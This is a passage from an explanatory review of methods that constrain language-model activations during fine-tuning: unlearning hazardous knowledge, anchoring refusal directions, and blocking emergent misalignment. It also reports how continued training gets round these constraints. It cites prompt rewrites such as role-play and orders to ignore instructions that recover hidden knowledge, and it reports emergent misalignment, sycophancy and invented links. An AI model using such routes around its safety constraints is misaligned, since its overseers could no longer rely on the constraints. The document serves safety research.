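For example, suppose the activations have two coordinates, with the relevant direction along the first and the irrelevant direction along the second. If the random vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the fixed length is 2, then c = (0, 2). An activation of (3, 1) on hazardous text gives a loss of (3 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² = 10, which training lowers mainly by removing the relevant part. If a column of weights has changed by (0.3, 0.4), only the 0.4 is outside the relevant direction, so the column adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the loss before weighting.

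The paper describes the irrelevant directions as perpendicular to the relevant ones, but the procedure doesn't ensure this, because it only makes directions perpendicular to others in the same set. The restriction on the weights may also be looser than it sounds, because the main experiment used 1,024 features to build its directions and the Gemma model's activations have only 2,304 dimensions.

The researchers tested SSPU on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, aiming to remove the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's security questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on those questions and on three tests of general ability. "Feature steering" subtracts a large multiple of one security-related feature whenever the model runs.

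| Method | Hazardous questions | General knowledge | Truthfulness | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| Feature steering | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |

SSPU reduced the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance and did little damage to its performance elsewhere. RMU was already within about two points of chance, so SSPU had little room to improve on it. The paper reports that SSPU's average advantage over RMU on the three general tests is 2.88%, but the scores in the table give about 1.1 points. These results come from one model, one subject and one random seed.

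Training and steering differed most clearly when the researchers rewrote the hazardous questions as hypothetical scenarios, role-play, short stories and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The steered model's accuracy rose to between 33% and 42%, so much of the knowledge had only been hidden. SSPU stayed at 25% or below on all four versions. This supports putting a constraint into the weights. It gives weaker support for using autoencoder features to do so, because RMU uses none and was only 2.8 points worse than SSPU on the rewritten questions.

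### Holding refusals in place with ProCon

A penalty can also protect a feature that the trainer wants to keep. Fine-tuning often makes chat models more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trace part of this to changes in the refusal direction. They compute this direction at each layer, much as Bhalla and colleagues did. They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed the direction during training. It moved away from the original direction in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

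Their method, ProCon, scales the original direction at each layer to length one, giving r, and adds a penalty of

|r·h_tuned − r·h_base|

for every layer and every answer token, where h_tuned and h_base are the activations of the model in training and the original model. If the original component along r is 1.5, a fall to 0.9 and a rise to 2.1 both cost 0.6. A one-sided penalty like BLOCK-EM's would charge only for the fall. In principle, the two-sided version also discourages the model from becoming too ready to refuse, but the researchers measured only harmful requests and reasoning, so they can't say whether harmless requests got more refusals.

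A weak penalty throughout training reduced the damage without affecting task performance. A strong one protected refusals better but made the model learn less. Du and colleagues therefore applied the strong penalty only at the start, when the direction changes fastest, and then continued with ordinary fine-tuning. In another version, they also added 1,000 safety-related examples. The first number in each pair below is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six sets of harmful requests, and the second is accuracy on the reasoning task. SWAT, a rival method, shifts more of the early learning to the parts of the model whose training harms safety least.

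| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Ordinary | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| SWAT | 27.8 / 66.8 | 31.4 / 76.4 | 55.9 / 75.4 |
| ProCon, weak throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| ProCon, strong at the start | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| SWAT with safety data | 24.8 / 67.2 | 11.0 / 76.8 | 20.9 / 76.2 |
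| ProCon, strong at the start, with safety data | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

All versions kept the improvement in reasoning, but the protection varied by model. The weak penalty did little for Llama 3, and SWAT did better than either version of ProCon on that model until the researchers added safety data. The starting phase also added about four passes through the data for the two Llama models and about sixteen for Qwen2, on top of the usual ten. Adding safety data roughly halved the number of added passes.

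The attack figures are somewhat crude, because an attack counts as successful unless the answer contains one of a fixed list of harmless phrases. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and its grades mostly agree with the attack figures. For Llama 2, however, the average grade was 1.39 with the strong early penalty and 1.44 once the safety data were included, so the extra data didn't make that model's answers less harmful on this measure.

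As with BLOCK-EM, a penalty at the last layer alone was less effective. In Llama 2, 48.3% of attacks succeeded when the weak version covered only the last layer, compared with 28.8% when it covered all layers. Constraining activations in earlier layers seems to matter whether the trainer wants to suppress a feature or preserve one.

ProCon also offers some evidence that constraining a model's internals works better than adding safe data, and that doing both works best. In Llama 2, attacks succeeded 35.3% of the time with the 1,000 safety examples added but no penalty, 20.5% with the strong early penalty alone and 12.9% with both. Combining them helped more when Du and colleagues deliberately put 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests into the training data. Attacks on Llama 2 then succeeded 67.1% of the time after ordinary training, 46.4% with the safety data, 39.8% with the strong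 early penalty and 15.2% with both.

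## How further training gets round a feature constraint

The main results for latent blocking come from a single pass through the fine-tuning data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the same penalty, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. At λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to the test questions were misaligned after two passes. After one pass, the rate was 40% with no penalty and 21% with a weaker penalty (λ = 1,000).

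In the longer runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, stayed at half its usual starting value instead of falling steadily to zero. Its average over the first pass was therefore about the same as in the shorter runs, but comparisons between the two kinds of run are only approximate.

The penalty term stayed near zero, which suggests that the 20 penalised features did not rise and the misalignment came from somewhere else. However, the penalty covers only the answers in the financial training data, while emergent misalignment appears on other questions. A feature could stay at the base model's level on financial advice and still rise when someone asks the model what it would do as ruler of the world.

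### Three possible routes

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, and more than one could be true:

- The features may have changed meaning, so that the penalty no longer acts on what it was meant to suppress.
- Other features at layer 20, where the penalty applies, may have taken over.
- Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, may have learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that the penalty allows.

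A small calculation shows how the second route could work, and why a single pass might not reveal it. Suppose two features at layer 20, a and b, both start at zero, and the later layers turn the sum a + 0.5b into misaligned answers. The training loss is ½(a + 0.5b − 2)², which is lowest when the sum is 2. If the trainer adds a penalty of 1,000a², a stops at about 0.001. The sum is still far below 2, so training keeps increasing b. The table shows the sum after different amounts of training (the learning rate times the number of steps).

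| Amount of training | Sum without a penalty | Sum with a penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The penalty makes the sum grow five times more slowly, but the sum still approaches 2. A larger λ would hardly change this, because it acts only on a.

### Testing the features and the later layers

To test whether the features had changed meaning, the researchers measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed layer-20 activations during the two-pass run. Reconstruction accuracy stayed stable. They also cite earlier findings that features often keep their function through chat training.

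This test is weak because the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations just as well as before even if the earlier layers began to represent fraud along the direction that used to represent sarcasm. A stronger test would steer the retrained model with the original 20 features and check whether they still controlled its misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe their measurement as a sanity check and conclude only that a change in the features' meaning is less likely to be the main cause.

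The test of the later layers is stronger because it changes the training itself. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the longer runs, misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't depend on changes in those layers. But in a single pass, the same freezing had helped the penalty reduce misalignment to 3%.

Layers 21 to 32 were frozen as they were in the base model, so the earlier layers must have learned to produce activations that the base model already turns into misaligned answers. The later layers may also contribute when they are not frozen.

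### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find where in a network a behaviour comes from. Researchers run two models on the same text, copy selected activations from one into the other without changing the weights, and check whether the second model's behaviour changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied activations from the base model into the model whose misalignment had returned to 32%.

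In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the prompt's activations at one layer at a time, then let the model write its answer. Replacing them before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the earlier layers are responsible. The experiment did not replace the answer's own activations, and it favours early layers because a change there affects what the answer can draw from the prompt at every later layer, while a change near the end affects only a few layers.

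The second experiment replaced the layer-20 activation of each new token as the model wrote its answer. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights, so they can't produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20.

Replacing the whole activation at a layer gives good evidence of where the signal is, but not of which features carry it. The replacement removes everything fine-tuning changed at that layer, including any features the dictionary misses. The result would be the same whether the signal came from those missed features or from original features that had changed meaning.

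### A second search and a longer list

The researchers looked for substitute features by repeating their three-stage search, this time comparing the base model with the model whose misalignment had returned. The 20 most promising features at layer 20 averaged 14 points for induction and repair combined, compared with 24 for the original set. The gap may be partly because this model had less misalignment to repair. The researchers found that features outside the original list can control the returned misalignment, as the second explanation predicts.

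The researchers then fine-tuned the base model again, this time penalizing 100 features drawn from both searches. Misalignment during extended training was consistently lower than when they penalized only the original 20, but the larger set only partly restored the protection.

The result doesn't prove that the model got round the penalty by using the newly found features, because the list had also become five times as long. In the single-pass experiments, the length of the list had mattered more than which model its features came from. Penalising 100 features from the first search alone would have been a useful comparison.

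Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that other features at layer 20 or earlier took over. This explanation fits the evidence best, but they have barely tested whether the original features changed meaning.

Penalising any fixed list of features may push training towards features outside it, because the list is drawn from those that mattered in earlier runs. A trainer can search again and add any new features found, but only after another run has gone wrong. A strong penalty on a long list can also destabilise training, and no list can include a concept that the dictionary lacks. Proposed remedies are to constrain several layers at once or adjust λ during training.

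A trainer might avoid the problem by stopping sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the target task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Stopping early won't always be enough, since the Llama model in the BLOCK-EM experiments reached 40% misalignment after one pass through the training data without the feature constraint.

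### Watching a concept move

Fel and colleagues found more direct evidence in an image classifier that training can get round a constraint. They trained DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly.

The background direction was the difference between the model's average activations on the two backgrounds, measured with 64 other birds shown on both. The classifier was then penalised for relying on this direction. One version of the penalty squares the rate at which the classifier's output changes as the activation moves along the direction.

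When the penalised direction stayed fixed, the classifier stopped responding to it, but the model began to represent the background along a different direction. Without a penalty, the background direction hardly moved. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps let the penalty follow the background, and raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%.

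In a simplified linear model, the new representation of the background grows faster when the learning rate is higher and when the penalty leaves more of the data unfitted. Moving the penalty to the new direction worsens the fit again, which encourages the model to represent the background in yet another way. A trainer therefore has to update the penalized direction faster than the model can replace it.

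This is easy with 128 labelled images, but each update to the BLOCK-EM list would require another round of steering tests. A direction computed from contrasting examples, such as the refusal direction, would take much less work to update.

A concept can also survive in a form that no single direction captures. Fel and colleagues used LEACE during training to remove information about the background at an intermediate layer. LEACE makes the average activation the same with and without a concept. They then tested how well probes could detect the background, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original linear probe scored 0.44 and a newly fitted one 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within the next two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

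For example, suppose the activations for land backgrounds are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for water (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two groups. But multiplying the coordinates gives 1 for land and −1 for water, and a later layer can compute something similar. Simply projecting out the background direction, the operation used in concept ablation fine-tuning, also left information that a nonlinear probe could read. Later layers may therefore still be able to use a concept after its direction is removed at one layer.

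### Removing more, or constraining the weights

The strongest counterexample is Nadaf's experiment, in which removing persona directions during fine-tuning left no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test questions. When the same number of random directions were removed instead, 27.5% of answers were still misaligned. Unlike the BLOCK-EM penalty, this constraint acted at three layers and removed the directions completely, which may have left training fewer ways round it. But the narrow behaviour disappeared too, so the constraint may have worked only by preventing the model from learning to give bad advice at all.

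Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead barely reduced misalignment, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the constraint. The model still learned the narrow task about as well as usual. A similar edit to the gradient also failed in Grant and colleagues' experiments. GRASP also acts on weight updates, so it may fail in the same way, though its projection may behave differently.

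The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. The trained model may have had other ways to produce misaligned answers, or removing the directions at that stage may be less effective.

### Steering that weakened its own direction

Bhalla and colleagues found another problem in their refusal experiments, where steering the model during training made the steering direction less effective afterwards. They wanted preference training to strengthen refusals, and at first they steered the model while it processed the chosen answers. When they then added different amounts of the refusal direction to the trained model's activations, its refusal rate changed less than that of models trained with other methods.

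Recomputing the refusal direction from the finished model reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The problem may therefore be partly due to the direction having moved, as the background direction did in the image classifier. The part that remained suggests that the model's refusals had become harder to control along any such direction. This would matter to a trainer who later wanted to use the direction to monitor or correct the model.

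The researchers suggest that training had got round the steering because some of the chosen answers trained the model to comply with harmful requests. They therefore steered towards refusal on the rejected answers instead, so that the added direction would account for the refusals there and the model wouldn't learn to avoid refusing. This worked better and kept the refusal direction more usable, although the researchers didn't test their explanation separately.

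Steering changes the activations at a particular layer, and training can lower the loss by counteracting that change. Correcting the reward instead leaves training free to find any internal change that fits the corrected reward.

Steering away from an unwanted trait can therefore make it stronger. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a seven-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Each condition was run only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the earlier calculation for steering with a negative strength.

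### Failure after the constraint is lifted

BLOCK-EM's longer runs failed while the penalty was still in place. A constraint can also work throughout training and fail later, when someone trains the model further without it. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who used a KL penalty to suppress emergent misalignment and found that very little training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread beyond the training domain.

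According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue that a model can become generally misaligned with smaller weight changes than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain. Soligo and colleagues also find that general misalignment is more stable. If so, the KL penalty holds the model in a state that it would tend to leave under ordinary training on the same data.

Protection sometimes lasts after the penalty is removed. For example, ProCon's strong early penalty still protected Llama 2's refusals after ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty. That fine-tuning used reasoning problems and general dialogue, so it may have encouraged misbehavior less than training on harmful advice would.

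The two kinds of failure need different tests and remedies. If a constraint fails while it is in place, the trainer can detect the problem by measuring misalignment at several points during a longer run, then stop earlier or extend the constraint to more features or layers. If it fails only after someone lifts it, the model may pass every test at the end of constrained training, so the trainer also has to fine-tune a copy without the constraint and test it. A company that controls all later fine-tuning can keep the constraint in place, but it loses that option once it releases the weights.

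## Whether behaviour changes only where it was meant to

A constraint that holds through later training can still change behaviour the trainer wanted to leave alone. If the recruiter suppresses gender to sort applicants more fairly, the model might lose track of related concepts, such as who is whose wife in a biography. It might also start every letter with "Dear Sir or Madam", or get worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

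Each of these problems needs its own measurement. Researchers have to measure neighbouring concepts to find out whether suppressing one concept changed only that concept. They have to compare prompts where the concept is unwanted with prompts where it is wanted to find out whether it changed only in the right contexts. They need standard benchmarks to test general abilities. Good results on one measurement don't guarantee good results on another. For example, preventative steering improved a model's answers about Faroese texts but kept another model from fully learning to write in capitals.

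### One kind of formatting at a time

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a correction affects only its target. Preference training on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B format its answers more heavily. In each run, the researchers corrected for one of five kinds of formatting (bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes), then counted all five in the model's answers to benchmark questions. A simple string search finds these formats, so the counts don't depend on another model's judgement.

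They report the share of the increase from preference training that a correction undid:

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with the correction) / (rate after DPO − base model's rate)

Suppose bold text appears in 20% of the base model's answers, 60% after DPO, and 30% after DPO with a correction for bold text. The correction removes 30 of the 40 percentage points that DPO added, so recovery is 75%. If tables rose from 5% to 25% and the same correction brought them down to 15%, recovery for tables is 50%, an off-target effect. Recovery above 100% means the format became rarer than in the base model.

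The corrections depend on detecting each format, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer 1,680 prompts with and without the format. They used the answers to compute a difference between average activations and to train several probes. As another detector, they took a single sparse autoencoder feature for each format. They used these detectors to correct the reward, steer the model during training or delete tokens from the training data. For comparison, they filtered out whole examples by pattern matching and tried inoculation prompts, such as one that asked for plenty of bold text and no other formatting.

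Deleting tokens and correcting the reward most consistently brought formatting back towards the base model's level, usually with little loss of accuracy. But most methods also strongly reduced formats they weren't meant to change. Autoencoder features affected those other formats less, whether used to filter tokens or to correct the reward, but they also reduced formatting less overall.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the linear probes had learned to detect formatting in general. They had tried to prevent this by including one other format among each probe's negative examples. The probe for bold text was trained to distinguish it from em dashes, but could still confuse it with emoji, horizontal rules or tables. Their choice of probe may have made this worse. A linear probe trained on labels for individual tokens had an F1 of 0.85 for bold text, compared with 0.67 for the one they used.

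Feature splitting probably explains the autoencoder results. It makes whole concepts harder to remove, but here it separates formatting into narrower features, so a correction for bold text is less likely to affect tables. The dictionary may also split bold text itself, for example into bold in Markdown and bold in LaTeX, in which case a correction that uses only one of those features would miss the other.

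### Why a perfect detector would still have side effects

Better detectors would still leave some off-target effects. Suppose 60% of a base model's answers are plain, 10% have only bold text, 10% have only tables and 20% have both, so each format appears in 30% of answers. If the preference data give one point for each format and β = 1, the reweighting formula raises each format's rate to 66.7%. The table shows the effect of subtracting a score for bold text from the reward, using detectors of different quality.

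| Detector for bold text | Bold text | Tables | Recovery, bold text | Recovery, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect | 42.5% | 53.8% | 66% | 35% |
| Misses half of the answers with bold text | 57.9% | 62.0% | 24% | 13% |
| Also responds to tables, half as strongly | 36.0% | 41.4% | 84% | 69% |

Even with a perfect detector, correcting the reward undoes about a third of the increase in tables, although tables still get their full point. The two formats tend to occur in the same answers, so making bold text less likely makes tables less likely too. Bold text also stays above the base model's 30%, because rewarding tables reinforces answers that contain both. The simple argument for correcting the reward doesn't account for these effects because it assumes that concepts are independent.

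The detector that misses half of the bold text is weaker than the perfect one, but no more selective. It recovers only 13% of the increase in tables, but the ratio of its effect on tables to its effect on bold text is about 0.53, the same as for the perfect detector. Some of the autoencoder features' apparent precision may also come from having a weaker effect overall. A fairer comparison would adjust every method until it reduced the targeted format equally, then measure the other four formats.

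Off-target effects are not always harmful. A trainer who removes bold text would welcome fewer tables too if the aim was plainer answers, but not if they only dislike bold text. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods should account for how concepts are related, so that a trainer can remove bold text while keeping formatting in general. One of their suggestions, which they haven't tested, is to subtract the shared part from the narrower concept. If formatting in general has the direction (1, 0) and bold text has (0.8, 0.6), this leaves (0, 0.6), which is specific to bold text. This would improve the detector, but bold text and tables would still tend to occur in the same answers.

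### Habits tied to particular prompts

The four oddities the audit found in Dolci are harder to correct because each combines a concept with a kind of prompt. For example, a trainer might want a model to stop flattering people who ask about physics but keep encouraging a nervous beginner. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent each habit with two to five versions of filtering or reward correction. The table shows the best version for each habit, and the last column gives the share of the increase that version undid.

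| Habit | Base model | Ordinary DPO | Best correction | Increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's physics question (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Crude fan-fiction content (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Made-up links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Benchmarks correctly named from a description | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |

All four habits became less common, but only the fall in made-up links was statistically reliable, and the corrected model still made up more than nine times as many links as the base model. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 14 attempts using the same prompts they report results on. Four of the 14 made the habit slightly worse.

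The invented links are the most surprising case. Dropping the 9,732 pairs whose chosen answer matched a pattern for web addresses, or 3.75% of the data, did not stop the model from learning to invent links. Correcting the reward helped even less, and the model still made up 399 links at the strongest setting. The model must therefore learn to invent links largely from pairs whose chosen answers don't contain them. Perhaps the remaining pairs favour thorough, official-sounding answers, and the base model tends to include links when it writes that way.

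Something similar seems to have happened with fan fiction. The two filters removed 0.3% and 0.1% of the preference pairs and had almost no effect. The researchers found a much larger group of crude stories in the example answers from the earlier stage of training, so the base model had already learned to write them. Any preference pair that rewards going along with an odd creative request could make such stories more likely, even if the request itself isn't crude.

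### Why a stronger correction hardly changed sycophancy

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to correct sycophancy in general. They measured it with 15 tasks, including tests of whether the model repeats a user's political views, gives up a correct answer when the user asks if it is sure, or sides with users who describe their own bad behaviour. The base model was already quite sycophantic, and DPO changed this only slightly. Correcting the reward brought sycophancy back to about the base model's level. Stronger corrections did not reduce it further, and the strongest ones lowered accuracy on general benchmarks.

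In the earlier worked example, a stronger correction did push flattery well below the base model's level. That example changed the reward for every possible answer, whereas DPO trains only on the pairs in the dataset. The correction for each pair depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so if both are equally sycophantic, it is zero however large λ is, and the pair does not train the model to be less sycophantic. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers outside the physics examples, so most pairs would have contributed little.

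Raising λ can still do harm because no detector is perfect. Suppose two answers are equally sycophantic, but the detector scores the chosen one 0.2 higher because it sounds more confident. At the start of training, the pressure to prefer the chosen answer falls from 0.50 to 0.45 with λ = 1. With λ = 16, it falls to 0.04, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair, even if the chosen answer is the only correct one. This could explain the lost accuracy, though the researchers didn't test it.

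The detector may also have measured real sycophancy poorly. It recognised sycophantic answers almost perfectly on held-out examples (an F1 of 0.97), but GPT-4.1-mini had written those examples to be sycophantic, and real sycophancy may be less obvious. The 15 tasks also cover different behaviours, so their average could stay flat even if a few improved.

Bhalla and colleagues take their success with playfulness as evidence that the method works when the data contain a clear signal. This is plausible, but making a trait stronger is a different test from removing one. A better test is to reduce a trait that differs clearly between the chosen and rejected answers. The experiments with planted traits did this, and the correction worked, although the researchers had created the signal themselves.

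### What average accuracy can hide

To check general abilities, the researchers averaged accuracy over 17 tasks, mostly mathematics, logic and exam questions. Under the strongest correction for playfulness, the average fell by 10.7 points, but the losses were very uneven. Accuracy fell from 25.5% to 0.3% on a set of logic puzzles and from 36.8% to 21.6% on a mathematics benchmark. A trainer who saw only the average would not know that the model could no longer solve almost any of the logic puzzles.

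The correction for poetic language, which applied only to creative writing, did much less damage. Even at twice the highest strength used for playfulness, accuracy on the logic puzzles fell by no more than 3.1 points. The model also scored 40 Elo points higher than the ordinary DPO model on a creative-writing benchmark, which on the usual scale means winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

A language model selected the training pairs by judging whether each chosen answer was really creative writing, with instructions to exclude practical content written in a creative style, such as an alien explaining how to reduce bias. This is a sensible way to limit a correction to the right context, but the experiment doesn't show how much the selection mattered. The two corrections used different traits, and the poetic one covered only 2.4% of the pairs, so correcting a random 2.4% might have been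 nearly as harmless.

There is also less evidence for Bhalla and colleagues' claim that the poetic language stayed within creative writing. They scored poetic style on 100 requests for scenes, stories, opening paragraphs and descriptions, all of them creative writing tasks. Accuracy benchmarks wouldn't detect poetic language elsewhere, because a model could explain a solution in flowery language and still get the answer right.

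### Checking the features themselves

Most of these tests measure behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about a feature. If a model behaves well on new prompts, the unwanted feature may be inactive, or it may be active but not yet affecting the answers. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, for example, recording the penalised features' activations on the test questions, as well as on the financial training answers, would show whether the constraint also held on the test questions.

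The refusal experiments came closer to testing this. After training, Bhalla and colleagues steered the models on 200 prompts they hadn't used to compute the refusal direction, to check how well it still worked.

Filtering the data and correcting the reward left the direction's effect much the same. Steering on the chosen answers weakened the effect, but only when the researchers used the direction to make the model comply. These results are useful evidence about a feature on new prompts, but they measure what the direction can do when someone steers with it, not how active it is in ordinary use.

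### Testing legitimate uses

Refusals also test whether behaviour changes only in the intended context, because a trainer wants the model to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. For the largest model, Tulu 3 70B, correcting the reward nearly eliminated harmful answers but caused more needless refusals. Steering on the rejected answers was weaker but more selective. It cut harmful answers from 19.7% to 8.8%, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. This result comes from a single setting on one model, so it is only a promising sign.

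The hardest cases are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. A model that has learned to refuse anything with violent words would refuse these requests but still pass a test that used only ordinary harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues included a set of harmless requests that look dangerous in their safety tests.

Other features need similar tests. A trainer who has suppressed a toxic persona should ask the model to write a convincing villain, and one who has discouraged tables should ask for a table. The formatting experiment can't show whether the model still produces tables on request, because a string search doesn't distinguish requested tables from unwanted ones. CRISP's questions about harmless biology are a better check, since knowledge about viruses has both legitimate and dangerous uses.

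### Suppressing a feature only under a condition

When a feature is useful in some contexts, a trainer could suppress it only in the others. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes this for classifiers that rely on artefacts, such as ink marks around skin lesions. It argues that suppressing an artefact in every case can harm performance, partly because the direction that represents the artefact may overlap with useful features.

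In the biographies example, the gender direction d = (0.6, 0.8) also includes some nursing vocabulary. Suppose a nurse's biography contains no gendered words and is represented as (2, 0). Ablating d changes this to (1.28, −0.96), and the rule that averages the two numbers gives 0.16 instead of 1. The classifier has lost most of its evidence for the right answer, although there was no gender signal to remove. If the trainer ablated d only when a biography contained gendered words, this nurse's score would stay at 1.

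Reactive correction checks which artefacts, if any, need correcting in each example, then runs part of the classifier again with only those artefacts suppressed. It could, for instance, correct an artefact only if it contributed to the prediction, which can be estimated with methods similar to those in SHIFT. The prediction for a lesion without ink marks would then not change.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a related method, CAST, for language models. Ordinary steering towards refusal can make a model refuse everything, so CAST adds a second vector that represents the condition, such as a certain kind of request. In simplified form, the steered activation is

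h' = h + gαv

where v is the refusal direction, α is the strength, and g is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 otherwise. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and then steers every token of the answer if the condition holds. It would therefore miss a problem that appears only partway through an answer. The method is also very sensitive to its settings, and an imperfect refusal vector can fail even when CAST has identified the request correctly.

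A condition can also determine the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) addresses models' tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of whether it is logically valid. The method estimates from the model's activations whether an argument is valid, then steers one way for valid arguments and the other way for invalid ones. A variant of CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 points on a small Llama model. However, the condition is almost the same as the answer, so some of the improvement may come from the method supplying the answer, with little change to how the model reasons.

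These methods decide when to intervene but then change the whole activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni and Sajjad, 2026) also selects which neurons to change. It leaves out neurons that don't reliably distinguish the unwanted concept from other text. For each remaining neuron, it checks whether the current value fits the unwanted concept better than it fits other text, assuming that the neuron's values follow a bell curve in each case.

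Suppose a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the two kinds of text are equally likely, a value of 1.5 implies a 73% chance that the text is toxic, so the method steers the neuron. A value of 0.4 implies a 23% chance, so the method leaves it unchanged. Fereidouni and Sajjad attribute most of their improvement to this second check. One possible weakness is that if a concept is spread thinly over many neurons, each might look uninformative on its own, and the method would leave most of the concept in place.

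A method that suppresses a feature only in certain contexts must recognise those contexts accurately, especially when they are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts call for suppression, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will suppress the feature correctly on 18 prompts and needlessly on 49. That is far better than suppressing it needlessly on all 980 other prompts, but 49 of the 67 interventions are still mistakes.

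CAST and *GAPS* also have to run whenever the model is in use, and anyone who has the weights can switch them off. Applying the condition during fine-tuning, as the poetic correction does, avoids both problems. The trainer can also use a slower, more accurate detector, because it runs only once on each training example. But the finished model has to distinguish the contexts without the detector, so the trainer still needs to test it both on prompts where the feature is wanted and on prompts where it isn't.
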